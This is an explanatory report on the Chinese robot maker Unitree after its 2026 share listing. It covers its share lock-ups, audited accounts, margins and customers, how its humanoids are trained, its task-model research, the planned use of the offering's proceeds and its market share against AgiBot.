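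That evening the Chinese government announced export controls on some legged robots, effective 29 December, and on 1 December Unitree's shares fell 8.04 percent, according to 易 (2026) in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*. The fall took about 26 billion yuan off Unitree's market value, some 14 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year. Exporters of robots that meet certain technical thresholds will need a license. 吕 (2026) reports in *机器人出口管制将实施，宇树等相关概念股走弱* that Morgan Stanley expects a limited effect on purely civilian products and estimates that industrial quadrupeds, the Unitree models most likely to meet the thresholds, bring in about 10 percent of the company's 2026 revenue. Investors may have feared wider restrictions, or some may have been taking profits after a steep rise. 林 (2026), in *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？*, says only that the announcement may have been the cause.

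### When the other shares can be sold

The free float will stay small until August 2027.

| Lock-up ends | Who can then sell | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Institutions, the last tenth of their allocation | 2.27 million |
| August 2027 | Most strategic investors | 5.0 to 5.9 million |
| August 2027 at the earliest | Investors from before the offering | up to about 237 million |
| August 2028 | CITIC's subsidiary, for the shares it bought in the offering | 0.81 million |
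| August 2029 | DeepSeek and the second employee plan | 1.38 million |

The range for August 2027 depends on whether Tencent's affiliate can sell then or must wait. The 237 million shares belong to outside investors and exclude those Wang controls. Some of these investors may also have to wait longer, because the 宇树科技 announcement sets lock-ups of either 36 months or at least 12 months for earlier shareholders.

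These older holdings are nearly eight times the free float, and their owners paid little for them. The three largest outside investors, Meituan, HongShan and Matrix Partners China, invested 651 million yuan in total, according to 中新经纬. That is about 8 yuan a share, so they could sell at a large profit even if the price fell back to 150.80 yuan.

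## How does Unitree make money, and who buys its robots?

Unitree earned 98 percent of its 2025 revenue by selling robots and robot parts. Its main customers are universities, laboratories and technology companies that want a robot to experiment on. They pay well, usually in advance, and Unitree builds its robots cheaply. As a result, it made a profit in 2025 while most of its rivals lost money. In 2026 its revenue has kept growing fast, but its adjusted profit has fallen.

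### The accounts for 2023 to 2025

The table uses the audited figures in the 宇树科技 draft prospectus of May 2026, rounded to the nearest million.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 3 | 107 | 868 |
| Quadruped robots | 119 | 231 | 698 |
| Robot components | 27 | 45 | 104 |
| Other products, rental and services | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| **Revenue** | **159** | **393** | **1,699** |
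| Net profit | −11 | 95 | 278 |
| Adjusted net profit | −18 | 78 | 591 |
| Cash from operations | 5 | 192 | 670 |

Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023, and by 2025 humanoids brought in more than half of its revenue. Sales of quadrupeds, its older business, tripled in 2025, and that increase made up 36 percent of the year's revenue growth, compared with 58 percent from humanoids. Unitree also sells components, including robot arms, mechanical hands and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Another product is a small exercise machine that uses the motor technology in its robots' joints.

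Government grants contributed 18 million yuan in 2025, about 5 percent of profit before tax, so Unitree doesn't depend on direct subsidies.

### Why 2025 has two very different profit figures

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the non-cash charge for employee shares. In June 2025 the employee shareholding vehicle bought new shares to maintain its percentage stake in the company, at a price far below what investors were paying. Accounting rules treat such a discount as a staff cost.

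- Net profit: 278.2 million yuan.
- Plus the employee-share charge: 349.1 million.
- Minus the net effect of other one-off items, such as grants and investment returns: about 36.5 million.
- Adjusted net profit: 590.8 million yuan.

Adjusted profit is the better guide to whether the robot business made money in 2025 and how that year compares with others. Net profit is what the shareholders earned after every cost, including the shares given to staff. Those shares were a real cost even though Unitree paid no cash, because they left the other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. At the 12.7 billion yuan valuation of the June 2025 funding round, 349 million yuan was worth about 2.7 percent of Unitree.

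Unitree may later record much larger charges for shares granted to employees. Wang's interest in the employee vehicle corresponds to about 34.7 million shares, or 9.54 percent of the shares that existed before the offering, and is to go to other employees. He plans to grant at least half of it in the two calendar years after the third anniversary of the listing. Unitree will record an expense for each grant based on the shares' market value at that time, minus what the employees pay, and spread it over the period they agree to stay. At the price of 1 December 2026, the 34.7 million shares were worth about 26 billion yuan, or 44 times Unitree's adjusted profit for 2025.

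Nobody knows what the shares will be worth in 2029 or how much employees will pay for them. But Unitree has so far counted the cost of grants to individual employees as a recurring expense. If it continues to do so, these grants will reduce adjusted profit as well as net profit.

### What a robot costs to make and sells for

Unitree's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 44.8 percent in 2023 to 60.4 percent in 2025. The averages per robot are the sales and production costs in the 宇树科技 prospectus divided by the number of robots sold.

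| Average per robot sold | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: revenue (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Humanoid: production cost (yuan) | 73,200 | 80,100 | 61,300 |
| Humanoid: gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Quadruped: revenue (yuan) | 38,300 | 32,300 | 30,300 |
| Quadruped: production cost (yuan) | 21,500 | 15,600 | 13,100 |
| Quadruped: gross margin | 43.7% | 51.6% | 56.7% |

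Components had a gross margin of 59.4 percent in 2025. The humanoid figures for 2023 are a poor basis for comparison because they cover only five early H1s, sold when buyers had few alternatives.

Unitree's average revenue per humanoid sold in 2025 was about 166,400 yuan (868 million yuan ÷ 5,215 robots). Dividing by the roughly 5,500 humanoids it shipped gives about 158,000 yuan, which is too low because the shipments include robots that customers had not formally accepted by the end of the year, and Unitree had not counted any revenue from those.

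In 2025 Unitree's margin rose on quadrupeds and fell on humanoids. The average quadruped became 16 percent cheaper to make, while its price fell by only 6 percent. The average humanoid became 23 percent cheaper to make, but its price fell by 36 percent, partly because the smaller G1 replaced the H1 as the main model and partly because Unitree cut prices as competition increased. Each humanoid still brought in about 105,000 yuan of gross profit, six times as much as a quadruped.

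### Why production is cheap

Wang says this is because Unitree designs and makes its most important parts itself. He told investors in an online question session on 7 August that this lowers the cost of materials, and that larger volumes have strengthened Unitree's position with suppliers (郑, 2026, *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*). The parts include electric motors, reducers (gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slower, stronger movement), lidar and other sensors. Humanoids and quadrupeds share some of these parts, so Unitree had already paid for much of the development before it sold its first humanoid.

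Outside suppliers make most of Unitree's mechanical parts to its designs, and other firms do routine work such as mounting chips on circuit boards and molding plastic. Unitree's own workers and contract labor then assemble the robots, mostly by hand. At the end of 2025 Unitree owned no buildings, and its production machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan. Such a business can expand without building factories first, but it saves less from automation. Materials made up 82 percent of production costs in 2025, so higher component prices would quickly reduce the margin. Unitree reported in May that memory chips and some other chips had become much more expensive since the start of the year.

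Unitree's prices are low for the industry. According to 郑, its cheapest quadruped, the Go2 Air, starts below 10,000 yuan, the R1 Air humanoid at 29,900 and the G1 humanoid at 85,000. But its humanoids sold for an average of almost twice the G1's starting price. Larger models such as the H1 explain some of the difference, and the versions Unitree sells to developers probably explain the rest.

A basic G1 can walk, run, dance and carry out other preset commands. The developer version, labeled EDU, also lets its owner install new software, algorithms and hardware. Laboratories need that access to study how robots learn to walk or handle objects. Unitree has also published 43 open-source projects since 2018, including tools for simulating its robots, training them and collecting data. A research group that buys a Unitree robot can therefore build on other groups' code, which makes the robot more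 useful to it.

These buyers help explain how Unitree can charge far more than its robots cost to make. A factory would compare the price of a humanoid with the cost of a worker or a conventional industrial robot, and Unitree concedes in its prospectus that both are better value in many industrial settings. A laboratory that studies humanoids has to buy a humanoid, so its main alternative is one from another maker.

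### Low overheads matter even more than the margin

Unitree's gross margin is well above those of the four companies it compares itself with: UBTech, Dobot, the quadruped maker Deep Robotics (云深处) and the humanoid maker Leju (乐聚智能). It differs from them even more in what it spends on selling, administration and research.

| 2025 | Gross margin | Selling, administration and research, share of revenue | Adjusted net profit, share of revenue |
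|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 60.4% | 19.8% (without the employee-share charge) | 34.8% |
| Deep Robotics | 52.8% | 47.0% | 4.5% |
| Dobot | 46.5% | 72.2% | −25.0% |
| Leju | 40.8% | 70.1% | −30.1% |
| UBTech | 37.7% | 65.7% | −35.7% |

Unitree would still have made a profit in 2025 with UBTech's gross margin, but it would have made a loss if it had UBTech's overheads instead.

Rapid growth is one reason for the low overheads. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, while research spending doubled and selling costs rose about 2.4 times. Fame also helped, since a well-known company needs fewer salespeople. Unitree also spent little on research for a company of its kind, 145 million yuan against roughly 507 million at UBTech. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) cites an investor who examined Unitree before investing and described its finances as somewhat conservative and its early research spending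 as restrained.

Unitree's low research spending raised its 2025 profit considerably. It spent 8.5 percent of revenue on research, compared with an average of 24.7 percent at the other four companies. At that average rate, it would have spent another 275 million yuan, almost half of its adjusted profit, though any tax saving would have reduced the effect on profit. Unitree acknowledges that it had invested relatively little in task models, and much of the increase in research spending in 2026 is going to them.

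### Who the customers are

Research and education account for more than 70 percent of revenue, according to a newspaper article by 龚梦泽 and 殷浩楠. They don't specify whether they mean all revenue or only revenue from humanoids. They describe the research and education market as mature and stable, and say the factory, logistics and security markets are only beginning to open.

Unitree lists State Grid, PetroChina, Sinopec, Amazon and the chemicals company BASF among the businesses that have used its robots, but its term for this use, 验证应用 ("validation application"), suggests trials more than routine work. Quadrupeds are more established in industry than humanoids, mainly in inspecting power equipment and helping firefighters. The Hangzhou fire service owed Unitree 2.5 million yuan at the end of 2025, making it one of the company's five largest debtors among its customers.

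No single buyer accounts for much of Unitree's revenue. The largest in 2025, a European customer that Unitree's prospectus does not name, accounted for 3.1 percent, and the top five together accounted for 12.1 percent. Unitree's own sales staff brought in 51 percent of product revenue by selling to final customers, while 38 percent came from sales to distributors and 11 percent from online sales.

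JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, was Unitree's second-largest customer. It mainly sells Unitree's consumer quadrupeds, and Unitree counts the revenue only after JD.com settles its account. Unitree made about 3,000 more quadrupeds in 2025 than it recorded as sold, mainly because many were still in JD.com's warehouses at the end of the year. Unitree has also opened its own shop in Wangfujing, a shopping district in Beijing.

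Customers usually pay all or part of the price before delivery. On average, Unitree waited about nine days in 2025 to collect what it was owed, while UBTech waited more than nine months. This makes Unitree's reported revenue more trustworthy, because a company that gives customers a long time to pay may never collect some of the money. Prompt payment also leaves Unitree with plenty of cash. At the end of 2025, before the offering, it had about 2.6 billion yuan in bank accounts, deposits and low-risk investment products, and no bank loans. Investors had put in 1.6 billion yuan over the previous two years.

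### Performances and rental

Unitree earns little directly from performances. Rental income falls in a minor category that also includes technical services, and the whole category brought in 23 million yuan in 2025, or 1.4 percent of revenue. The Spring Festival Gala is a marketing cost, and Unitree cites its promotion around the 2026 show as one reason its selling expenses rose sharply in the first quarter.

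Shows matter more for the robots they lead other companies to buy. Six G1s danced and did somersaults at a concert by the singer Wang Leehom in December 2025. Rental firms also buy humanoids to hire out for events. Unitree doesn't disclose how many of its robots go to these firms, but it warns that rental demand is short-term and that a decline could lead to price competition among robot makers. If bookings no longer cover the cost of new robots, rental firms will stop buying them and may sell their used robots in competition with new ones.

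The gala also seems to have brought in buyers at home. Sales in mainland China rose from 172 million yuan in 2024 to 944 million in 2025, which Unitree attributes to the dance at the 2025 gala, government support for the industry, and the general rise of AI. Because these happened at the same time, their separate effects are hard to measure.

### Sales outside mainland China

Unitree's overseas sales more than tripled in 2025, to 732 million yuan, but their share of product revenue fell from 56 to 44 percent because domestic sales grew even faster. Its overseas markets include the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of its five largest customers in 2025 were overseas, one in Europe and two in Asia.

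Unitree's large overseas business suggests that its robots sell on their merits, since foreign laboratories have no reason to favor a Chinese supplier. It also exposes the company to tariffs, export rules and exchange rates. Most overseas customers pay in dollars, and currency movements cost Unitree 23 million yuan in 2025, after small gains in the previous two years.

### Results in 2026

Unitree's revenue growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026 and recovered in the third. The table combines figures from the company's prospectus with the nine-month results published in October. The second-quarter figure for 2026 is the nine-month total minus the first and third quarters.

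| Revenue (million yuan) | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 251 | 423 | 68% |
| Second quarter | 525 | about 729 | 39% |
| Third quarter | 391 | 665 | 70% |

The third-quarter growth rate makes the quarter look better than it was, because the rate is measured against the third quarter of 2025, when sales had dropped. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 9 percent lower than in the second. Still, first-half revenue was about 1,152 million yuan, above the top of the range that Unitree had forecast in May.

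Profit has been weaker. In the first quarter, adjusted profit fell 53 percent to 40 million yuan, as research spending rose by 38 million and the gala promotion added to selling costs. Cash from operations fell from 240 million yuan to 34 million. In the third quarter, net profit fell 17 percent to 113 million, and research spending rose 250 percent to 127 million, according to Yicai Global. The company attributes the increase in research spending to AI models, computing power, a larger research team and new products.

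Two figures for the first nine months seem to contradict each other. TechNode's *Unitree’s first post-IPO report shows quarterly revenue growth of nearly 70%* (2026) gives a 271 percent rise in net profit and a 19 percent fall in adjusted profit. The growth rates imply the following figures for 2025:

| January to September (million yuan) | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit | about 104 | 387 | +271% |
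| Adjusted net profit | about 430 | 349 | −19% |

Net profit rose 271 percent while adjusted profit fell because an employee-share charge reduced net profit by 349 million yuan in 2025, and there was no comparable charge in 2026. Without the charge, 2025 net profit would have been about 453 million yuan, and the 2026 figure would have been a fall of about 15 percent. (The adjusted profit for 2026 is also 349 million yuan, by coincidence.) Adjusted profit is therefore the better measure for this period. By that measure, Unitree earned less than a year earlier, although its sales rose 56 percent.

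Higher research spending explains roughly half of the decline in Unitree's profit margin. Net profit fell from about 35 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 17 percent in the same quarter of 2026, while research spending rose from about 9 percent of revenue to 19 percent. The rest of the decline must have come from other changes, such as lower prices, more expensive components or higher selling costs. Unitree can slow its research spending later, but it has much less control over competitors' prices or the cost of chips.

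## What can the robots do, and what will the new money be spent on?

Unitree's humanoids can run, dance, box and do backflips, but they cannot yet compete with people at most physical work. They lack a good enough task model, the robot's "brain". Unitree sought 4.2 billion yuan and planned to spend about 2 billion of it on developing such models. The offering raised about 1.7 billion yuan more than the whole spending plan costs.

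### What is inside a G1

The G1 humanoid is about as tall as a nine-year-old child and weighs 35 kg. The basic version has 23 joints, costs 85,000 yuan in China and runs for about two hours on a battery that the user can swap quickly. The version with 43 joints has 12 in the legs, 14 in the arms, 3 in the waist and 14 in a pair of three-fingered hands.

An electric motor drives each joint through a reducer, which increases the motor's torque (turning force). An encoder measures the joint's angle, and a driver circuit compares it with the software's target and corrects the motor's current within milliseconds. According to its prospectus, Unitree packs all of this and the cooling into one sealed housing, and shapes the gear teeth to withstand the shock of each footstep. A G1's knee produces up to 90 or 120 newton-meters of torque, depending on the version. At 90, it could hold about 30 kg,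 most of the robot's own weight, at the end of a 30-centimeter lever.

A depth camera and a lidar measure the distance to nearby objects, and an inertial sensor measures tilt and acceleration. Laboratories can supplement the basic onboard processor with a more powerful computer to run larger AI models on the robot.

The hands limit what a G1 can lift. Unitree lists a two-jaw gripper that can hold 20 kg, a three-fingered hand that can hold about 0.5 kg and a five-fingered hand that can hold 4.5 kg. The five-fingered hand has 20 joints and 94 touch sensors, but the arm also has to carry the hand's own weight of 1 kg.

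Battery life is another limit. Each battery lasts two hours, so a robot would need four for an eight-hour factory shift. Unitree also concedes in its prospectus that nobody has tested the endurance, computing speed and durability of such robots on a large scale.

### How a robot learns to move

Engineers used to program a walking robot with equations for its balance and a library of fixed movements. Unitree now relies mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Most of the practice takes place in a simulator, where a fall costs nothing. The method works roughly as follows:

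1. Engineers build a simulated copy of the robot with the same weights, joint limits and motor strength.
2. A neural network receives the joint angles, the body's tilt and a command, such as "walk forward at one meter per second". Many times a second, it outputs a target angle for each joint.
3. The simulator gives each moment a score, called the reward. For walking, the reward might be points for matching the commanded speed, minus points for wasted energy and a large penalty for falling.
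4. Training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over time, and large numbers of simulated robots practice at once.

The total reward is usually a weighted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one moment and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the network makes 50 decisions a second, a reward one second away counts about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. So a step that uses a little extra energy now but prevents a fall a second later still scores well.

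No simulator matches reality exactly, and a network trained only on one perfect simulated floor may let the robot fall on a real one. Developers therefore vary the floor's friction, the robot's weight, the strength of its motors and the delay in its signals during simulation. A network that keeps the simulated robot upright under all of these conditions will probably work on the real robot too. Unitree also measures how its real robots respond and uses the results to reduce the difference between simulation and reality.

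Developers can teach a robot to dance or punch by giving it points for staying close to a recorded human movement. For the martial arts show at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, Unitree says it also built a general motion model to join different moves smoothly, another model to track each robot's position during violent movement, and a power system to handle sudden surges of current. The robots changed places at up to 4 meters per second, and one somersaulted more than 3 meters high from a launcher.

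### Why this does not produce useful work

Reinforcement learning suits running and dancing because a simulator can calculate how well the robot performed. Speed, posture and balance depend on one well-understood machine and a floor. Housework and factory work are much harder to simulate because they involve thousands of different objects, many of which bend, slip or spill. Success at a task such as tidying a room is also hard to express as a formula.

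A stage show also leaves the robots few decisions to make. The choreographer chooses the moves in advance, the stage is flat, and the robots do not have to recognize or handle unfamiliar objects. A worker who puts parts into a box has to keep doing it all day, even if the movements are easy.

Unitree argues that the technology behind its gala performance will carry over to practical work. In its view, coordinating many robots would help in warehouses, resisting pushes would help in assembly and carrying, and vaulting over tables would help robots climb stairs and get through tight spaces. This is plausible for balance and movement, but practical work also requires a robot to choose the right object, such as which box to pick up.

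Quadrupeds already do some useful work in inspection, which is mostly a matter of getting sensors to the right place. The industrial B2 can take cameras and gas sensors through a plant. It can walk for more than five hours without a load, carry over 40 kg and climb a 45-degree slope.

A human operator can also make the decisions. People remotely control some of the G1s that have become famous for chatting with crowds, such as "Edward Warchocki" in Poland. A video of a humanoid doing something clever is therefore weak evidence about its AI unless the maker says who or what was in control.

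### "Superman" and the speed records

Unitree says its "Superman" humanoid reached 12.66 meters per second (about 46 km/h) and made a two-meter standing jump in an August 2026 demonstration. That peak speed is about 2 percent above Usain Bolt's, which was roughly 12.4 meters per second, but it does not show how long the robot can sustain it or whether the robot would beat Bolt over 100 meters.

Race results give a better idea of sustained speed. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, Unitree's H1 ran 400 meters in 1 minute 28 seconds and 1,500 meters in 6 minutes 34 seconds. The table compares its average speed in those races with Unitree's published peak speeds.

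| Date | Robot | Speed (meters per second) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | H1 | 3.3 | Unitree's peak figure |
| 2025 | H1 | over 5 | Unitree's peak figure |
| August 2025 | H1 | 4.5 | Average over 400 meters in competition |
| August 2025 | H1 | 3.8 | Average over 1,500 meters in competition |
| Early 2026 | H1 | 10 | Unitree's peak figure |
| August 2026 | "Superman" | 12.66 | Unitree's peak figure |

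In the 2025 races, the H1 averaged 4.5 meters per second over 400 meters, which supports Unitree's published peak of slightly above 5 for that year. It took about twice as long as the best human runners. The published peak has nearly quadrupled since March 2024. That is very fast progress in motors and motion control, but it is weak evidence of progress in task models.

### Two designs for a task model

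Unitree is developing two kinds of task model. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Developers typically start with a model that can already interpret pictures and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks. To make a recording, a person often steers the robot's arms by remote control, so each recording pairs camera images with the correct movements.

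With a VLA, nobody has to write rules for each task, and training on many tasks may help the model with new ones. However, the model needs a great many recordings and has no separate way to check what a movement will do before the robot makes it.

A world-model-action model, or WMA, adds a world model, which predicts how a scene will change if the robot makes a certain movement, for example by generating a short video of the result. The robot can use these predictions to choose a better action. Developers can also use them as extra practice material, which is cheaper than running real robots. However, the predictions may be wrong, and errors build up when each predicted scene is the starting point for the next.

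Unitree says the industry has not agreed on either design, and mentions a third that pairs a slow model for planning with a fast one for movement. Working on several designs lowers the risk of choosing the wrong one, but it divides the research budget.

### One task, step by step

If someone asked a G1 with three-fingered hands to move a cup from the table to the dishwasher, each step would depend on a different mix of parts.

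| Step | Parts involved | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Task model | The robot takes a cup that someone is still using |
| Find the cup | Camera, task model | The depth camera misses clear glass |
| Walk to the table | Lidar, motion control | A foot catches on a cable |
| Grip the cup | Task model, hand | The cup slips, or a full mug exceeds the 500-gram limit |
| Carry it | Task model, motion control | The robot stays upright but spills the drink |
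| Place it in the rack | Task model, arm, hand | The cup knocks over a glass |
| Check the result | Task model | The cup has fallen over and the robot leaves it there |

Most of these failures involve the task model or the hand. A WMA could predict that tilting a full cup will empty it, whereas a VLA would avoid the spill only if it had learned from its recordings to keep full cups level.

Small error rates also add up. If the robot succeeds at each of the seven steps 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will put away a single cup correctly about 70 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will put away one cup correctly 93 percent of the time, but ten in a row only about half the time. A robot can recover from some mistakes, but only if it detects them. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a robot is ready for a home or factory.

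### What Unitree's own models have done

Unitree has announced three task models under the name UnifoLM and published the first two as open source. The table shows the tests that Unitree describes.

| Model | Announced | Design | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 | September 2025 | WMA | Various tasks on several types of real robot; 10 to 20 rounds of interaction in generated video |
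| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | January 2026 | VLA | 12 manipulation tasks on real hardware |
| UnifoLM-X1-0 | Early 2026 | Industrial task model | Assembling joint motors and other tasks in a trial at Unitree's own factory |

The VLA-0 result is the clearest of the three. A single trained model did all 12 tasks, which is harder to achieve than training a separate model for each and closer to what a general-purpose robot needs. But the prospectus doesn't give the success rate, the number of attempts, the working speed or how much the objects and the room varied. Without those details, readers can't compare VLA-0 with other developers' models or with a person.

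The factory trial is more relevant to Unitree's business, because motor assembly is work that the company otherwise pays people to do. Reliability matters most here too, because if a robot assembled nine motors in ten correctly, someone would still have to inspect all ten.

Wang gave a more modest account in August, the day after the listing. He said Unitree's robots were doing simple testing tasks in its own factories, according to China Daily's *Unitree bets on 'self-evolving' AI to accelerate robot revolution* (2026). He said the company was also trying robots in car factories and experimenting with household uses, but had held back from large-scale deployment because the robots were not yet efficient or versatile enough to compete with people across a wide range of tasks.

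According to 宇树科技, the G1 can hold a conversation because it includes a fairly mature language model, but Unitree had not yet put its own task models into its products on a large scale.

Other developers have also been moving from trials toward regular use. The US company Figure began a trial of its Figure 02 humanoid at a car factory in 2024, and Tesla has mainly used its Optimus for internal development and testing. The prospectus describes all companies' task models as still in research and testing. Unitree has a reason to describe the field this way, because it started serious work on task models only in 2024.

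Unitree can sell robots even if another company builds the best task model. Galbot (银河通用), a Chinese company that develops its own AI models for robots, bought 18 million yuan of Unitree robots and parts in 2025. It used some for research and resold others after adding its own software. The two companies share a director, and Unitree says it charged market prices. But if buyers start to care more about the task model than the body, companies like Galbot could keep most of the profit and buy the cheapest suitable robot.

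### Could AI speed up the work?

Wang plans to speed up progress through what he calls "self-evolving physical AI". An AI model would search research papers, write control code for a robot, test the code in simulation and run it on a real machine. Engineers and other AI systems would assess the results and feed them into the next round. Wang told the conference that a major breakthrough, meaning robots that can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks, could come within two to ten years, according to China Daily.

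Such a system could save engineers a lot of time. It would probably help motion control first, because a simulator can test thousands of ways of walking and score them automatically. Progress on handling objects will be harder to speed up, because simulations of handling are less reliable and tests on real robots take time. The breakthrough could take two to ten years, and Unitree's research plan lasts three, so the money could run out well before it arrives.

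### Where the planned 4.2 billion yuan will go

Unitree planned four projects, three for research and development and one for a factory. The research projects are due to take three years, and the factory is due to take two. The table is based on the itemized budgets in Unitree's prospectus.

| Million yuan | Task models and motion control | Robot hardware | New products | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
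| Buildings | 0 | 655 | 0 | 309 | 964 |
| Equipment | 402 | 110 | 51 | 209 | 772 |
| Research staff | 721 | 185 | 228 | 0 | 1,134 |
| Computing, materials and other research costs | 899 | 160 | 166 | 0 | 1,225 |
| Contingency and working capital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 106 | 106 |
| **Total** | **2,022** | **1,110** | **445** | **624** | **4,202** |

Model research gets 48 percent of the money, and its share is larger if buildings are left out. The hardware budget includes 655 million yuan to buy and fit out a research center that all three research projects will share. Without the building, hardware research gets 455 million yuan, less than a quarter of the budget for models.

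The model project covers motion control as well as task models. Its largest expense category includes renting computing power. Unitree also plans to build a large collection of real-world recordings, a cheaper remote-control system for making them, and software to label them automatically. It would use simulated data for situations that are hard to record.

Unitree is furthest behind on data. Wang told investors on 7 August that the company trains its models on large amounts of data from real robots, 郑 reports. But according to the May prospectus, its data collection and factory trials had been relatively small until then because it was not yet clear which technical approach and uses to prepare for. One advantage is that Unitree can build the robots it needs for data collection at cost.

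Unitree plans to spend an average of 674 million yuan a year on the model project alone, including 240 million on staff. That is more than four times the company's entire research spending in 2025. At the end of that year Unitree had 184 researchers, five of them with doctorates, so it will have to hire many specialists in a field where they are in great demand. The new research center will have 74,000 square meters of floor space, about 400 for each current researcher. Even allowing for laboratories and test areas, Unitree must be planning for a much larger team.

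Research costs still appear in Unitree's accounts when money from the offering pays for them. Staff, computing and other running costs for the three research projects average about 786 million yuan a year, compared with an adjusted profit of 591 million in 2025. Unitree spent 127 million yuan on research in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 508 million a year. If it keeps to its plan and records the project costs as they arise, research will reduce profit by more over the next few years than it does now. The prospectus warns that spending on the projects could hurt results if they don't bring the expected benefits.

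Unitree's new products may include "mecha" robots. Wang told investors that the company is exploring them alongside humanoids and quadrupeds, with the aim of taking over strenuous and dangerous work, according to Yin (2026), in *Unitree’s Wang Xingxing says robot firm will explore broader range of product*. Unitree already lists one large machine of this kind, the GD01, which weighs about 420 kg, can switch between two and four legs, and walks at about 5 km/h. The company suggests using it for research and civilian transport.

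The factory, a more conventional investment, will have about 79,000 square meters of floor space, automated assembly lines, testing equipment and an automated warehouse. Owning a factory would reduce Unitree's dependence on landlords and on contract labor, which cost it 68 million yuan in 2025, but the building and machines will cost money even if demand falls.

### What happens to the extra 1.7 billion yuan?

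The net proceeds of 5.917 billion yuan exceed the cost of the four projects by 1.715 billion yuan, which is almost as much as the hardware and factory budgets combined.

According to the draft prospectus, if Unitree raised too little, the board would decide which projects were most urgent and the company would cover the gap with its own money. The prospectus does not specify a use for any surplus. At the online question session in August, Wang promised in general terms to put the money to good use and speed up the projects, 郑 reports.

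China's securities regulator limits how companies can use surplus money raised from investors. Under its 2025 rules, a company may spend the surplus on existing or new projects, or on buying back and canceling its own shares. It may not use the surplus to repay bank loans or add it permanently to its working capital. It must announce a specific plan for the surplus by the time the original projects are complete, and until then it can keep idle money in low-risk investments.

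Unitree had about 2.6 billion yuan in cash and low-risk investments at the end of 2025. The proceeds of the offering bring the total to about 8.5 billion yuan, enough to pay for the four projects twice. The company could therefore expand its model research, start new projects or wait.

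## How large is the demand for humanoid robots, and is Unitree still the leader?

The research firm Counterpoint estimates that robot makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026). Unitree was probably the largest maker in 2025, but its Shanghai rival AgiBot has shipped more since then. Buyers use most of the robots for shows, research and data collection, and analysts disagree about how long this demand will last.

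### Who shipped the most in 2025?

In its prospectus, Unitree claims more than 5,500 humanoids and 32.4 percent of the world market, which implies a world total of about 17,000. But three research firms rank AgiBot first. In the table, Omdia's estimates come from TechNode (2026), IDC's from CGTN (2026) and Counterpoint's market shares from Robotics and Automation News (2026).

| Estimate for 2025 | World total | AgiBot | Unitree |
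|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's prospectus | about 17,000 (implied) | not given | over 5,500 |
| IDC | about 18,000 | about 5,200 | below AgiBot |
| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | 31%, or about 5,000 | 27%, or about 4,300 |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | 5,168 | 4,200 |

Unitree's audited accounts are the best check on these numbers. They record 5,215 humanoids sold in 2025, about 1,000 more than Omdia's estimate and 900 more than Counterpoint's. Replacing the estimates with Unitree's own shipment figure puts the company a few hundred robots ahead of AgiBot. Unitree's figure also excludes wheeled robots, while AgiBot's probably includes the wheeled G2. Omdia seems to have raised its estimate later, since Fortune (2026) cites an Omdia figure of more than 5,000 robots for each company. Unitree therefore probably did rank first in 2025, as it claims, but by a small margin.

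### AgiBot's lead in 2026

IDC and Smart Analytics Global both put AgiBot ahead of Unitree in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global. Smart Analytics Global estimates 8,400 robots for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree, out of 19,100 worldwide (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) gives higher numbers but also puts AgiBot ahead. The table combines Counterpoint's first-half figures with its third-quarter shares, as given in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The third-quarter units are those shares multiplied by 16,000, the minimum world total for the quarter.

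| Maker | First half, units | First half, share | Third quarter, units | Third quarter, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 9,700 | 43% | about 4,600 | 28.8% |
| Unitree | over 7,000 | 31% | about 4,200 | 26.1% |
| UBTech | about 1,000 | 4.4% | about 3,200 | 19.8% |
| Galbot | over 1,100 | 5% | about 800 | 5.0% |
| World | over 22,000 | 100% | over 16,000 | 100% |

AgiBot's lead over Unitree shrank from 12 percentage points in the first half to less than 3 in the third quarter. Unitree shipped about 4,200 humanoids that quarter, up from an average of 3,500 a quarter in the first half, while AgiBot shipped slightly fewer than its first-half average. UBTech's shipments changed the most, rising from about 500 robots a quarter to 3,200, which accounts for roughly half of the growth in the world total. Counterpoint attributes UBTech's rise to a new line of lifelike robots that deal with visitors.

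AgiBot has also overtaken Unitree in revenue. Its co-founder Peng Zhihui put first-half revenue at close to 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), compared with 1.15 billion at Unitree. In 2025 Unitree was well ahead, with 1.7 billion yuan to AgiBot's 1.05 billion. But AgiBot is a private company, and outsiders can't check its figures against full published accounts.

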